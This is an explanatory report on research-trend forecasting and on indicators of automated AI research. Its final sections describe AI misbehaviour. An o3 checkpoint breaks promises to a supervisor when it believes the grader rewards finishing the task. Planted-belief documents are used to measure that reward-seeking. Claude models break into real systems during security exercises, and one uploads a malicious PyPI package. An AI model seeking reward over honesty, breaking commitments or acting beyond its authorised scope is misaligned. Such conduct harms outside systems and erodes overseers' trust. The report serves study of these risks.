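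Rahkovsky and colleagues applied the method to CSET's map in October 2020. They scored the 55,975 clusters that had at least 20 papers from the previous 12 months, using four inputs:

| Input | How they calculated it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Age of papers | Average of 1 ÷ (age + 1) over the cluster's papers | 0.473 |
| Years since the peak | 1 ÷ (years since the cluster's share was highest + 1) | 0.292 |
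| Papers in top sources | Logarithm of the number in 250 leading journals and conferences | 0.113 |
| Age of citations | The same kind of average as for papers, but over the citations they received | 0.1 |

A paper from this year adds 1 to the first average, and one from nine years ago adds only 0.1. The researchers converted all four inputs to standard deviations above or below the average cluster, then multiplied each by its weight and added them up. They flagged the 2,000 highest-scoring clusters, or 3.6 percent of all clusters.

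Klavans and colleagues give the numbers for a cluster on software-defined networks, a way of running computer networks, as it stood in 2014:

0.473 × 5.03 + 0.292 × 3.47 + 0.113 × 3.12 + 0.1 × 0.54 = 3.80

This was the highest score in computing that year, and the cluster's share then grew 46 percent a year. The age of its papers accounted for more than 60 percent of the score. A forecast of this kind mostly assumes that a young cluster at its peak will keep growing.

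Rahkovsky and colleagues used the weights that Klavans and colleagues had estimated from Scopus, Elsevier's database of papers. For the last input, the earlier study had used the change in how recent a cluster's own references were, while the CSET version used the age of citations to the cluster and kept the weight of 0.1. That weight is too small for the switch to have mattered much. The larger weights may have mattered more, because nobody re-estimated them for CSET's data, which had patchier citation links.

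The model flagged 161 of the 600 AI clusters, or 27 percent, for extreme growth between May 2020 and May 2023. That was more than seven times the rate for all the clusters it scored. The flagged clusters included interpretable machine learning, hate speech detection, soft robotics and autonomous driving.

### From the backtest to the track record

Very few clusters grow this fast, so a model that never flagged anything would be right more than nine times out of ten. Klavans and colleagues therefore borrowed a measure from weather forecasting, the critical success index, which ignores the easy cases where nothing happened and nobody expected it to:

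critical success index = correct flags ÷ (correct flags + false alarms + missed cases)

The researchers say that the best forecasters of major storms three days ahead are right in about a third of their warnings and miss about half of the storms. For 100 storms, such forecasters would issue 50 correct warnings and 100 false alarms, and miss the other 50 storms. The index is then 50 ÷ 200, or 0.25, which the researchers adopted as their target.

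Rahkovsky and colleagues tested the model by making forecasts from data for 2014, 2015 and 2016 and comparing each with what happened in the following three years. The index averaged 0.17 for all clusters and 0.19 for AI clusters, though the AI figure ranged from 0.08 to 0.43 depending on how the clustering algorithm had divided the papers.

Several years of use gave a worse result. ETO's *Predicting Areas of Extreme Growth with the Map of Science* reported in 2026 that the model had turned out to have a precision of only about 10 percent. To compare this with the backtest, suppose that a model flags exactly as many clusters as really grow. Every false alarm then goes with one missed case, and the two measures are related by a simple formula:

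index = precision ÷ (2 − precision)

An index of 0.17 corresponds to a precision of about 29 percent, and a precision of 10 percent to an index of about 0.05.

| | Precision | Critical success index |
|---|---|---|
| Target taken from storm forecasting | 33% | 0.25 |
| Backtest on 2014–2019 | ~29% | 0.17 |
| Record in use | ~10% | ~0.05 |
| Flagging clusters at random | 4–9% | 0.02–0.05 |

The last row is the base rate, the share of all clusters that grow extremely fast. Adding up the counts that Klavans and colleagues published gives a rate of about 4 to 6 percent for clusters with at least 20 papers. ETO puts it at just under 9 percent in its newer data. The model did about twice as well as chance if the base rate is 4 to 6 percent, but barely better than chance if it is 9 percent.

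In an early analysis, CSET counted 50,076 clusters with "historical extreme growth", around two-fifths of the map. This much higher figure can't serve as a base rate for the forecasts because it was based on average annual growth over the previous three years and didn't require clusters to pass an earlier peak.

A simple rule that flags every cluster at its peak share is a useful comparison. In the Scopus data for 2013, 5,397 of the larger clusters were at their peak share, and 967 of those went on to grow extremely fast, as did only 210 other clusters. The rule would have had a precision of 18 percent and an index of 0.17, the same index as the four-input model got in its backtest. The full score did better on Scopus, with an index of about 0.27 for 2014, so the other inputs added something there. It is less clear that they did on CSET's data.

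ETO does not explain the fall from 29 percent to 10. One possible reason is that CSET began flagging more clusters. The early analysis lists 4,187 forecasts of extreme growth, over twice as many as the original 2,000, and lower-ranked clusters are less likely to grow. But this cannot account for the whole fall, because overall precision would still have been 14 percent if the first 2,000 had kept their precision and every added cluster had failed. The age of the model's weights is another likely cause. Klavans and colleagues fitted them to forecasts for 2013 and 2014, and their tests stopped at 2015. CSET was still using the same weights after a pandemic had disrupted publishing and its own data sources had changed.

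The 10 percent figure covers all fields. If it applied to AI, only 16 of the 161 clusters would have grown as predicted. The forecasts may have been more accurate for AI, because computing was one of the method's stronger fields on the 2014 Scopus data. In that test, 43 percent of flagged computing clusters grew, compared with 20 percent in a group of subjects that included law, economics and politics. The 161 clusters are hard to check individually because CSET has since redrawn its clusters.

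This also weakens conclusions that relied on the forecasts. Rahkovsky and colleagues used them to compare research funders, and found that the US National Science Foundation and the European Research Council were more involved in clusters expected to grow than the European Commission was. If most of those clusters didn't grow, the comparison still usefully shows which funders support young fields, but not which ones choose fields that go on to grow.

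### The neural network that replaced it

ETO's new model is a small neural network that makes a yes-or-no forecast for each cluster from 141 features, including past publication counts, the share of preprints and reviews, international collaboration and the cluster's age. ETO trained it on forecasts dated 2015 through 2022, the last year with a known three-year outcome. ETO also repeated the clusters that had grown extremely fast in the training data to give them extra weight, since otherwise the network could have done well by always forecasting no.

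ETO kept 20 percent of the clusters out of training and tested the new model on them, where it saw "huge gains in predictive power" over the old type of model. But analysts can no longer easily see why the model flagged a cluster, whereas anyone could break down the old score with a calculator.

The test clusters came from the same years as the training clusters, so the results show that the network works on clusters it hasn't seen, but they don't show whether it works on years it hasn't seen. If the pandemic boosted a certain kind of medical research in 2020, the network could learn this from the training clusters and apply it to the test clusters. It has no training data from 2026 through 2028, the years it now forecasts. The surge of AI-assisted papers in those years could also push some AI clusters over the 8 percent threshold.

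ETO could test this with data it already has. It could train the network only on forecasts from 2015 through 2019, whose outcomes were known by the end of 2022, and then have it forecast 2023 through 2025. Until someone does that, the old model's record is a good reason to expect the network to do worse in use than in testing.

Klavans and colleagues found two more reasons for caution. Later citations affect which cluster an older paper is assigned to, so a test on past years can benefit from information that a real forecaster would not have had. They thought the effect on the clusters was small but did not measure its effect on forecasts. In the older of their two maps, accuracy also dropped sharply for forecasts dated to the year the map was built or the two years before it, and they couldn't say why. ETO's current forecasts use data through 2025 and a map from December 2025, so they fall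 within that range.

The AI clusters that the network now flags include one on vision-language models for controlling robots and one on AI agents in space exploration. Their outcomes will not be known until 2029. The Emerging Technology Observatory's documentation for the clusters still describes the old four-input model, so users may misunderstand where the flags come from.

Outsiders who want to try a different approach can use data that Boyack and Klavans (2022) released under a CSET contract. The data include 81 possible indicators for 20,747 clusters and show which clusters grew.

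### Foretell and the wisdom of crowds

CSET opened a forecasting website called Foretell in June 2020. CSET's *Introducing Foretell* (2020) explains that the aim was to learn what technology and security would look like in 2025. Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020) pointed out that crowds are good at putting probabilities on specific events in the near future but struggle with broad questions like this one. "Will tensions rise?", for example, lacks the definite answer that a question about trade next year would have.

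Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020), in *Future Indices*, tried to get around this by breaking the large question into small ones. They started with three scenarios for 2025:

- **Tense Economic-Security Balance:** tensions between the United States and China rise while the AI industry booms.
- **Virtually Integrated:** tensions ease, the industry booms and much of its work is remote.
- **Domestic & Securitized:** tensions rise, the industry declines and it depends more on military money.

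For each scenario they listed trends that would point toward it, such as rising tensions, and for each trend they chose figures to represent it. About 1,000 people, mostly graduate students, had signed up to forecast those figures. CSET compared the crowd's average forecast with a projection of past data and called the difference the trend departure:

trend departure = (forecast − projection) ÷ width of the projection's 95 percent confidence interval

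The division makes a surprise in a steady figure count for more than the same surprise in an erratic one. For trade between the United States and China in 2020, the projection was $635 billion and its interval was $151 billion wide. The crowd forecast $510 billion, and the actual value was $560 billion:

- Crowd: (510 − 635) ÷ 151 = −0.8
- Actual: (560 − 635) ÷ 151 = −0.5

The crowd's error was therefore 0.3, and the projection's was 0.5.

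CSET's *Crowd Outperforms Projections from Historical Data in Early Results* did the same for all 16 figures whose outcomes were known by March 2021. The crowd's average error was 0.28, compared with 0.54 for the projections. The crowd was clearly closer on nine figures, clearly worse on two and about equal on five. It wrongly expected funding for facial recognition companies and criticism of the technology in the news to stay on trend, but both fell.

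CSET advised caution because the sample was small and because some questions stayed open during the period they covered, so forecasters could have seen part of the answer. It checked earlier forecasts on the questions most at risk of this and found little difference.

The pandemic also made trend projections easier to beat. About two-thirds of the crowd's advantage came from three questions: remote jobs for software engineers, visas for Chinese nationals, and news about privacy and security. Forecasters in 2020 could learn from the news that offices had closed and travel had stopped, but projections from earlier data could not include that. On the other 13 questions, the crowd still did better but by a much smaller margin, with an average error of about 0.25 compared with about 0.35 for the projections.

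### From a good forecast to a scenario

The hardest step is deciding how to interpret the figures in light of the large question, and it would remain even if every figure were forecast perfectly. Page and colleagues represented tensions between the United States and China with four figures. The crowd's trend departures toward more tension were 0.9 for trade, 1.1 for visas, 0.5 for American public opinion and 0 for Chinese flights into Japanese airspace. The simple average is 0.6. The researchers show that giving trade half the weight and the flights a tenth raises it to 0.8. Someone who thought military behavior mattered most could instead give the flights half the weight and get 0.4.

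The choice matters even more when one adds up the trends to compare scenarios:

| Trend | Departure | Tense Balance | Virtually Integrated | Domestic & Securitized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising tensions | 0.6 | For | Against | For |
| More military AI research spending | 0.2 | For | Against | For |
| More commercial AI research spending | 0.2 | For | For | Against |
| More skilled migration | −0.3 | – | For | Against |
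| More remote tech work | 5.2 | – | For | Against |
| Simple average | | 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.9 |

Page and colleagues did not calculate the last row because they thought there were too few figures and that doing so would magnify errors in choosing and weighting them. They concluded that the two scenarios with rising tensions were the most likely. Virtually Integrated ranks first in the simple average, entirely because of remote work. Their conclusion was more sensible, since a pandemic had sent programmers home without making the two governments friendlier, but they reached it through their own judgment rather than from the crowd's numbers.

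The AI industry was booming in 2025, judging by private investment alone, so the Domestic & Securitized scenario was wrong. Of the other two, Tense Economic-Security Balance looks closer, given American controls on chip exports to China. But the brief included no rule for deciding which scenario came true, so nobody can score its scenarios the way CSET scored the trade forecast.

CSET's next study had a more modest aim, which was to use the crowd to find out why experts disagreed. CSET asked 17 stakeholders whether relations between the Defense Department and Silicon Valley would improve over five years. It then asked them and nearly 400 Foretell users to forecast related figures. The optimists expected higher revenue for large technology companies, more military contracts for those companies and greater public confidence in the military. On all three, the crowd sided with the stakeholders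 who expected relations to stay the same or get worse.

A crowd with a good forecasting record can help settle experts' disagreements about a number, but not about what the number means. For example, nearly half of the optimists thought a stronger technology sector would improve relations with the Pentagon, and none of the others did. A perfect forecast of the sector's strength would not have settled that disagreement. CSET interviewed only 17 people, so the differences between the groups may also reflect whom it happened to interview.

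According to CSET, Foretell became part of INFER, a larger program supporting US government decisions, in January 2022. INFER later became the RAND Forecasting Initiative, whose website still carries the Foretell posts.

### Showing the clusters to experts

CSET has also tried using the map to prompt experts' thinking rather than to make forecasts. For *Staying Current with Emerging Technology Trends*, Probasco and Schoeberl (2024) invited six people who knew the Defense Department's work on AI to discuss a short list of research clusters.

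To make the list, Probasco and Schoeberl began with the 34,387 clusters that contained a paper affiliated with the department. They kept those where such a paper was central or highly cited and where papers in other clusters had cited the department's work. They then required that at least half of a cluster's papers be about AI and that papers in other clusters cite its recent papers unusually often. This left 17 clusters, all of which had grown faster than at least 90% of comparable clusters. They used past growth, not CSET's extreme-growth forecasts.

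A cluster on forged images and how to detect them surprised the experts most. Most hadn't known about this research, and they thought it could matter for disinformation and secret operations. They also noticed that eight of the clusters concerned robots or navigation, and that together these might affect the military's plans for drones. They learned nothing new from clusters on basic subjects such as deep neural networks. The experts with the widest professional networks benefited least from the list.

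They also noticed that large language models were missing, two years after ChatGPT came out. Probasco and Schoeberl attribute this to the time it takes for research to appear in papers and clusters, and to their own selection rules. Starting from the military's publications probably made this worse, because the department publishes mostly basic research. The omission did no harm because the AI specialists in the room spotted it at once, but an official without a background in AI might have taken the list as complete.

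The experiment doesn't show that the selection method works, because there was nothing to compare it with. The papers in the forgery cluster were almost eight years old on average, so the subject wasn't new, even though it was new to the experts. Six specialists might have found something equally interesting in 17 clusters picked at random. CSET could find out by mixing selected and random clusters in one list, asking experts which deserve attention, and checking a few years later whether they chose well.

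## Could indicators show that AI research is being automated?

CSET has also studied how far AI systems could take over the work of building their successors, a question its databases can do little to answer. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) summarizes an expert workshop on the subject and lists 14 indicators worth tracking. OpenAI, the evaluation group METR and others have since published several measurements of this sort. They suggest that AI development has sped up, but it is harder to tell how much of this comes from AI doing the research.

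### Why CSET held a workshop

The closed-door workshop ran for a day and a half in July 2025. CSET invited people from leading AI companies, government, universities and civil society, including some with opposite expectations about the pace of AI progress. Thomas Larsen had co-written "AI 2027", a scenario of very rapid progress, and Sayash Kapoor had co-written "AI as Normal Technology", which predicts slower change.

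CSET probably used a workshop because it lacked data to count. Toner and colleagues note that little research exists on AI researchers' daily work, and that outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to release. Much of the question also concerns the future. A workshop can bring out the assumptions behind a disagreement, but it can't measure how common each view is, and "broad consensus" here means agreement among the people CSET invited.

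The participants agreed that AI companies already use their best models for research, often before releasing them. One researcher said that on well-chosen tasks AI could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. A company employee had used internal tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models. The participants also broadly agreed that runaway acceleration is possible and worth preparing for, but they disagreed about how likely it is.

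### Four ways automation could go

Toner and colleagues describe four scenarios:

- **Explosion:** AI does a growing share of the research, and each improvement speeds up the next. Productivity rises from perhaps 20 percent above the human level to 10, 100 and then 1,000 times that level.
- **Fizzle:** AI also does a growing share, but the results are too small to drive further gains, and capabilities level off early.
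- **Amdahl's law:** AI speeds up some tasks, such as coding, but people still have to do others, and those limit the overall pace.
- **Expanding pie:** Progress keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do, so they remain central even if progress is fast.

Amdahl's law comes from computing. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s)

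Suppose AI does 80 percent of the work 100 times faster. The overall speed-up is 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.008), or about 4.8 times. Making the AI infinitely fast would raise that only to 5, but keeping it 100 times faster and increasing its share of the work to 99 percent would raise it to about 50. The speed-up therefore depends heavily on whether AI can do the last and hardest tasks.

The participants also disagreed about what would happen outside the AI companies. A system that is excellent at AI research might quickly learn to do biology or run a factory, or it might need large amounts of new data and slow trial and error in each field. The second possibility would give governments more time to respond.

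### Why the same evidence fits rival views

At first, all four scenarios look alike to outside observers, because in each, AI takes on more work and progress speeds up. When AI can do half the work, the formula gives a maximum speed-up of two times, whether or not AI will later be able to do the other half.

People on both sides can also explain away evidence against their view. In 2025, AI models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could see this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools. If AI then automates many more tasks, the person who expected slow progress can reply that those were the ones that were easy to specify and check.

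Evidence about the hardest tasks is therefore the most useful. Toner and colleagues describe research work as a ladder that rises from engineering to running experiments, then to having ideas, and finally to setting strategy. They suggest measuring how long AI takes to climb each rung, but warn that evidence about the top rungs may appear only shortly before full automation. In January 2026, they knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs.

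### Who holds the data?

The ratings in this table come from Toner and colleagues. "Easy" means especially feasible to collect now.

| Indicator | Who can collect it | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing tasks that take people a long time | Outside evaluators | Valuable, easy |
| Handling messy, poorly specified tasks | Outside evaluators, with better tests | Valuable |
| Learning new facts and skills on the job | Outside evaluators, with better tests | Valuable |
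| Tests of engineering | The public or outside evaluators | Easy |
| Tests of running experiments | The public or outside evaluators | Easy |
| Tests of research ideas | Outside evaluators, with better tests | – |
| Tests of strategy and leadership | Outside evaluators, with better tests | – |
| Hiring and layoffs in research | Companies, though postings are public | – |
| How companies divide research spending | Companies | – |
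| Size and difficulty of the tasks they give AI | Companies | Valuable |
| Kinds of work that research requires | Companies | – |
| Gap between internal and public models | Companies | Easy |
| Speed of progress in training methods | Mostly companies | Valuable, easy |
| Researchers' impressions | Company staff | Valuable, easy |

CSET's databases could supply none of the six indicators rated valuable. Hiring is the only item on the list that CSET already tracks.

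Outside evaluators can test only the models they have access to. METR's November 2026 update covers public models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies publicly called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, reads their letter as a claim that the companies are close to fully automating AI research. The signers know the work firsthand, but they chose to sign, so the letter doesn't show what a typical employee thinks.

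### What would papers, postings and patents show?

CSET's usual records might show some signs of automation, most of them late.

| Record | Possible sign | When outsiders could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Job postings | AI companies advertise for fewer research engineers | Within weeks |
| Papers | Authors publish more, or credit AI with the work | Within months, though full counts take a year or two |
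| Patents | Companies file for automated research methods | Usually 18 months after filing |
| Research clusters | A cluster on automated AI research appears | About September 2029 at the earliest, if it depends on papers from December 2026 |

All four signs have other explanations. A company might stop advertising for engineers because it is short of money. Toner and colleagues also warn that in a fast takeover, AI could sideline researchers before hiring patterns changed. Paper counts have already surged at universities and elsewhere, which shows little about what happens inside the leading companies. A company might keep a successful automated research method secret rather than patent it, as it might with better training methods.

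These records could probably detect automation spreading slowly through thousands of laboratories, but they would be much worse at detecting a sudden change at one company.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts the next token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation:

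log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the correct token)

If a model gives the correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the three terms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the average is 0.77, where lower is better.

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published this figure for 13 of the company's models, from GPT-3.5 onward. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed it as a common measure for comparing developers and setting safety standards. As Kaplan describes the proposal, each company would commit not to pass a certain level until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

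OpenAI tested all the models on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. A year at the old rate raised the typical probability of the correct token by about 2 percent, and a year at the new rate would raise it by 17 percent.

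This is good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved quickly in 2026, but it doesn't show who or what made the improvements. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong post, offers an explanation that doesn't require automation. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming together. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied two years of human research at once, and used computing power it hadn't been able to use well before.

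This explanation fits the timing well. If OpenAI was mostly catching up, loss should fall more slowly once it has used up the backlog, but if automation is driving the decline, it should continue or get steeper.

Mowshowitz (2026) questions the measurement itself in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noting that the test sample is small and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens, which affects the average. But that change came with GPT-4o in 2024, so it can't easily explain a break in 2026. A bigger problem is that the test uses only code, so adding more code to the training data could lower the loss without making the model better at other things. The chart also leaves out training compute, as Raschka points out, so readers can't separate the effect of better methods from that of bigger training runs.

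Loss also doesn't reflect gains from later training, such as those in GPT-4o, o1 and o3. Mowshowitz observes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. If automated research improved only later training, this chart wouldn't show the improvement.

The opposite seems to have happened in 2026, when loss broke its trend but two broad measures of capability did not. One, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combines many AI tests into a single score. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output. A model that predicts text better may gain less from writing out a long chain of reasoning. If so, a sevenfold change in the loss trend could mean a much smaller change in what the models can do.

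### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR examined Anthropic from the inside, which let it learn more than public records could show. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees, and reviewed data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use.

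METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of the ECI, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave a ratio of 1.4.

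*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. If the rate of progress doubled and AI supplied 80 percent of the gain, AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast. By Amdahl's formula, that requires AI to have sped up at least 44 percent of the work, assuming test scores rise in proportion to research output.

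The best rival explanation is reasoning training. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an earlier speed-up on three of four measures at about the time reasoning models arrived. In a later comment in the LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist argues that this speed-up came mainly from OpenAI, in 2024. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled in late 2025, and nostalgebraist asks why that isn't the same effect a year later.

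METR thinks causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. METR's estimate deserves some weight because it saw private evidence that nostalgebraist could not see. A one-time gain from reasoning training should leave Anthropic on a faster but steady trend, while compounding automation should make the trend steeper again.

The finding also doesn't show which of CSET's scenarios is right. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes it as strong evidence that full automation will come sooner than he thought, but only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion. In his view, a doubling rules out the strictest claims that a shortage of compute for experiments will hold research back, but the shortage could still set in later, when AI has sped up everything else.

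METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders can't check that evidence, which Anthropic said it redacted to avoid helping other developers.

Anthropic's public account was also less complete than its private one. In August it said publicly that AI had not yet sped up its research "by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic called it plausible in the private version that the overall effect did exceed 2, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The difference matters because Anthropic uses an early warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic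 risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

### The gap between internal and public models

Public test results lag behind actual AI capabilities if companies keep their best models to themselves. Toner and colleagues think a company may wait longer to release its best model if automated research gives it an advantage over competitors.

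OpenAI's loss chart gives some evidence of such a gap. It includes an unreleased model that scored better than GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's strongest public model, but doesn't show how much more the unreleased model can do.

A company could automate much of its research with a model that no outsider has tested. Papers, patents and public benchmarks might show little sign of this until the company released that model or a successor. If companies stopped releasing their strongest models, even a perfect test of public models would no longer show what the most capable models can do.

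### What could companies disclose?

The workshop produced no firm recommendations. Toner and colleagues suggest that companies could give the government detailed information in private and publish a more general version. Companies could do this voluntarily through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, or the government could require it, perhaps under the Defense Production Act. The European Union's code of practice and California's SB 53 already require some openness about advanced AI, but they barely cover automated research.

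Some participants with government experience worried that strict disclosure rules could backfire. Companies already share some information informally, and a legal duty might lead them to have lawyers review every disclosure. Fixed requirements could also become outdated. Toner and colleagues therefore include informal requests and invited testimony among the options, along with protection for employees who report serious dangers even when no law has been broken.

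Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* builds on CSET's findings with a broader proposal that companies disclose how far they have automated their research, how they manage the risks and what incidents have occurred, along with information on AI progress in general.

Some useful disclosures would reveal few trade secrets. A company could publish the date its researchers first used each model, which outsiders could compare with the release date. For models that stay internal, it could report scores on a few standard tests without describing its training methods. Disclosing the share of experiments that AI designed would be harder, because companies would first need to agree on what counts as designing an experiment.

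## Can any of these records show how a future AI system will behave?

Automated research could bring more capable AI systems sooner, but papers, job postings and patents can't show how those systems will behave. For example, they can't show whether a more capable model will resist correction, such as by carrying on after someone tells it to stop or by working around an attempt to retrain it. OpenAI calls openness to correction "corrigibility" and has tried to train it into a model, along with honesty and other traits. A government would like to know in advance whether such training will work on later and more capable models.

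### Applying the four questions

The event hasn't happened, so it has left no record. The more capable model doesn't exist yet, and nobody has told it to stop.

Once the model exists, logs of its work will be the best evidence of how it responds to correction. The company that built the model will own those logs. Companies sometimes publish such logs, but outsiders can't rely on them to do so.

The records that CSET and similar projects collect are easier to get, but they describe what people do:

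| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | Researchers studied how to keep models correctable | Whether the methods work on the new model, and whether its developer uses them |
| Job postings | A company wanted people to test its models | What those people will find |
| Patents | Somebody invented a way to shut a system down | Whether it works on a model that tries to get around it |
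| Investment deals | A company can afford to train a larger model | What the training will reward |
| Military tenders | An army wants a system that acts on its own | Whether the system will obey a recall order |
| Estimates of computing power | How large a training run could be | How size affects behavior |

Even if one of these records closely matched the behavior of current models, it might not match that of future systems. CSET could find out that most of its first growth forecasts were wrong, but nobody can run a similar check on systems that don't exist yet.

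### What tests can reach

Researchers can much more easily find out whether a current model resists correction, because they can give it a task, interrupt it and see what it does. They still have to show that the test measures resistance to correction.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control. Three of the researchers rated each study on whether it measured the intended property, whether it covered all of that property, and whether the result would carry over to the real world. They then combined the ratings into a grade for each property:

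- **Weakly plausible:** self-preservation, strategic deception, reward hacking (cheating to get a high score), agency, persuasion, and goal misgeneralization (pursuing the wrong goal in a new situation).
- **Speculative:** autonomous replication, where the two available studies pointed in opposite directions.
- **Weakly implausible:** situational awareness, or how well a model understands what it is and what situation it is in.

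Self-preservation is the closest of these to resisting correction. "Weakly plausible" was also the overall grade for loss of control. The grade describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability.

No study scored high on how well its results carry over to the real world. Uuk and colleagues think this may be unavoidable for the most dangerous abilities, since no responsible researcher would let a model spread across the real internet to test whether it could. The review also covers only models released up to mid-2025, so its grades may not apply to newer models. Some later evidence bears more directly on the question about correction.

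### A model that changes with its grader

AI companies use reinforcement learning to improve their models. An automated grader scores what the model does, and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. A model can learn to do what people want, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward, which is called reward-seeking. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because both kinds of model act alike whenever the grader rewards what people want.

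Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model had learned about its grader:

1. They used a language model to write thousands of fake documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader prefers one thing and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of the tested model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
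3. They gave both copies the same task and measured how much their behavior differed.

The researchers, from OpenAI and the testing organization Apollo Research, tried this on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, then either break the promise or fail to finish its coding job. The table shows how often it broke the promise, with each figure based on about 300 attempts.

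| Stage of training | Taught that the grader rewards finishing | Taught that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version kept its promise more often than the early one when it had learned that honesty was rewarded, and much less often when it had learned that finishing was rewarded. A model like this would probably accept correction in a test that seemed to reward accepting it. That result would be weak evidence of how the model would act when finishing the task seemed to be rewarded more.

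The late version also responded more strongly to the grader in a task about falsifying reports. In 14 coding tests on harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, the grader's influence rose during training. The relative influence of users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law changed much less.

Højmark and colleagues also tried the method on models they had trained to please a particular party. It mostly identified the right party, but for a model trained to please users, it pointed slightly toward the grader on three of four sets of tasks. Another group had trained two models in a way that led them to cheat on coding tests. The grader's average pull rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one of these models and from 2 to 15 in the other.

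Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow as companies use more reinforcement learning. This assumes that a trend within one training run will continue in new models, which will have different graders and tasks, as well as safety training. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) compared versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find an increase in reward-seeking.

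That failure isn't decisive, because Højmark and colleagues needed many adjustments to get reliable results, and they warn that a negative result on a new model could come from a poor setup. Olmo 3 probably also went through much less reinforcement learning than o3. Still, one positive training run and one failed replication are too little evidence to treat the trend as general. The method may also stop working if future models notice that somebody has planted a belief in them.

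### When Anthropic's models reached the real internet

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from, and fifteen outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation.

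Anthropic's researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 log with small changes. In one experiment, they inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope, and counted how often the model stopped at once:

| Position of the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| No reminder | 0% |
| Immediately before the model's next action | 90% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
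| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |

This directly measures how one model responds to correction. The model usually followed a new instruction, but the effect faded within a few turns of its own work.

In another experiment, the researchers added signs that the target was real. At one point in the log, these signs raised the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 percent, but the model still went ahead about 45 percent of the time, as it had before. When a line stated outright that the system was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22 percent of replays it searched for a simulated way to upload it.

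These results concern actions the model had taken in a real setting, which most of the studies in Uuk and colleagues' review did not examine. But they come from replays of one log, and Anthropic found no sign in any of the incidents that a model had goals beyond its task or tried to evade oversight. The results are better evidence of a model acting recklessly to finish a task than of a model protecting itself from being changed.

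The frequency of the behavior is also hard to estimate. As of July, Anthropic had found three incidents in 141,006 test runs where a model could have reached the internet. It later found a fourth that this search had missed, then scanned about 481 million transcripts without finding another as serious. But in a simulated copy of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. The two rates are compatible because few of the earlier runs put a model in that situation. If companies start giving models long security tasks on open networks, the old rate will be a poor estimate of the new one.

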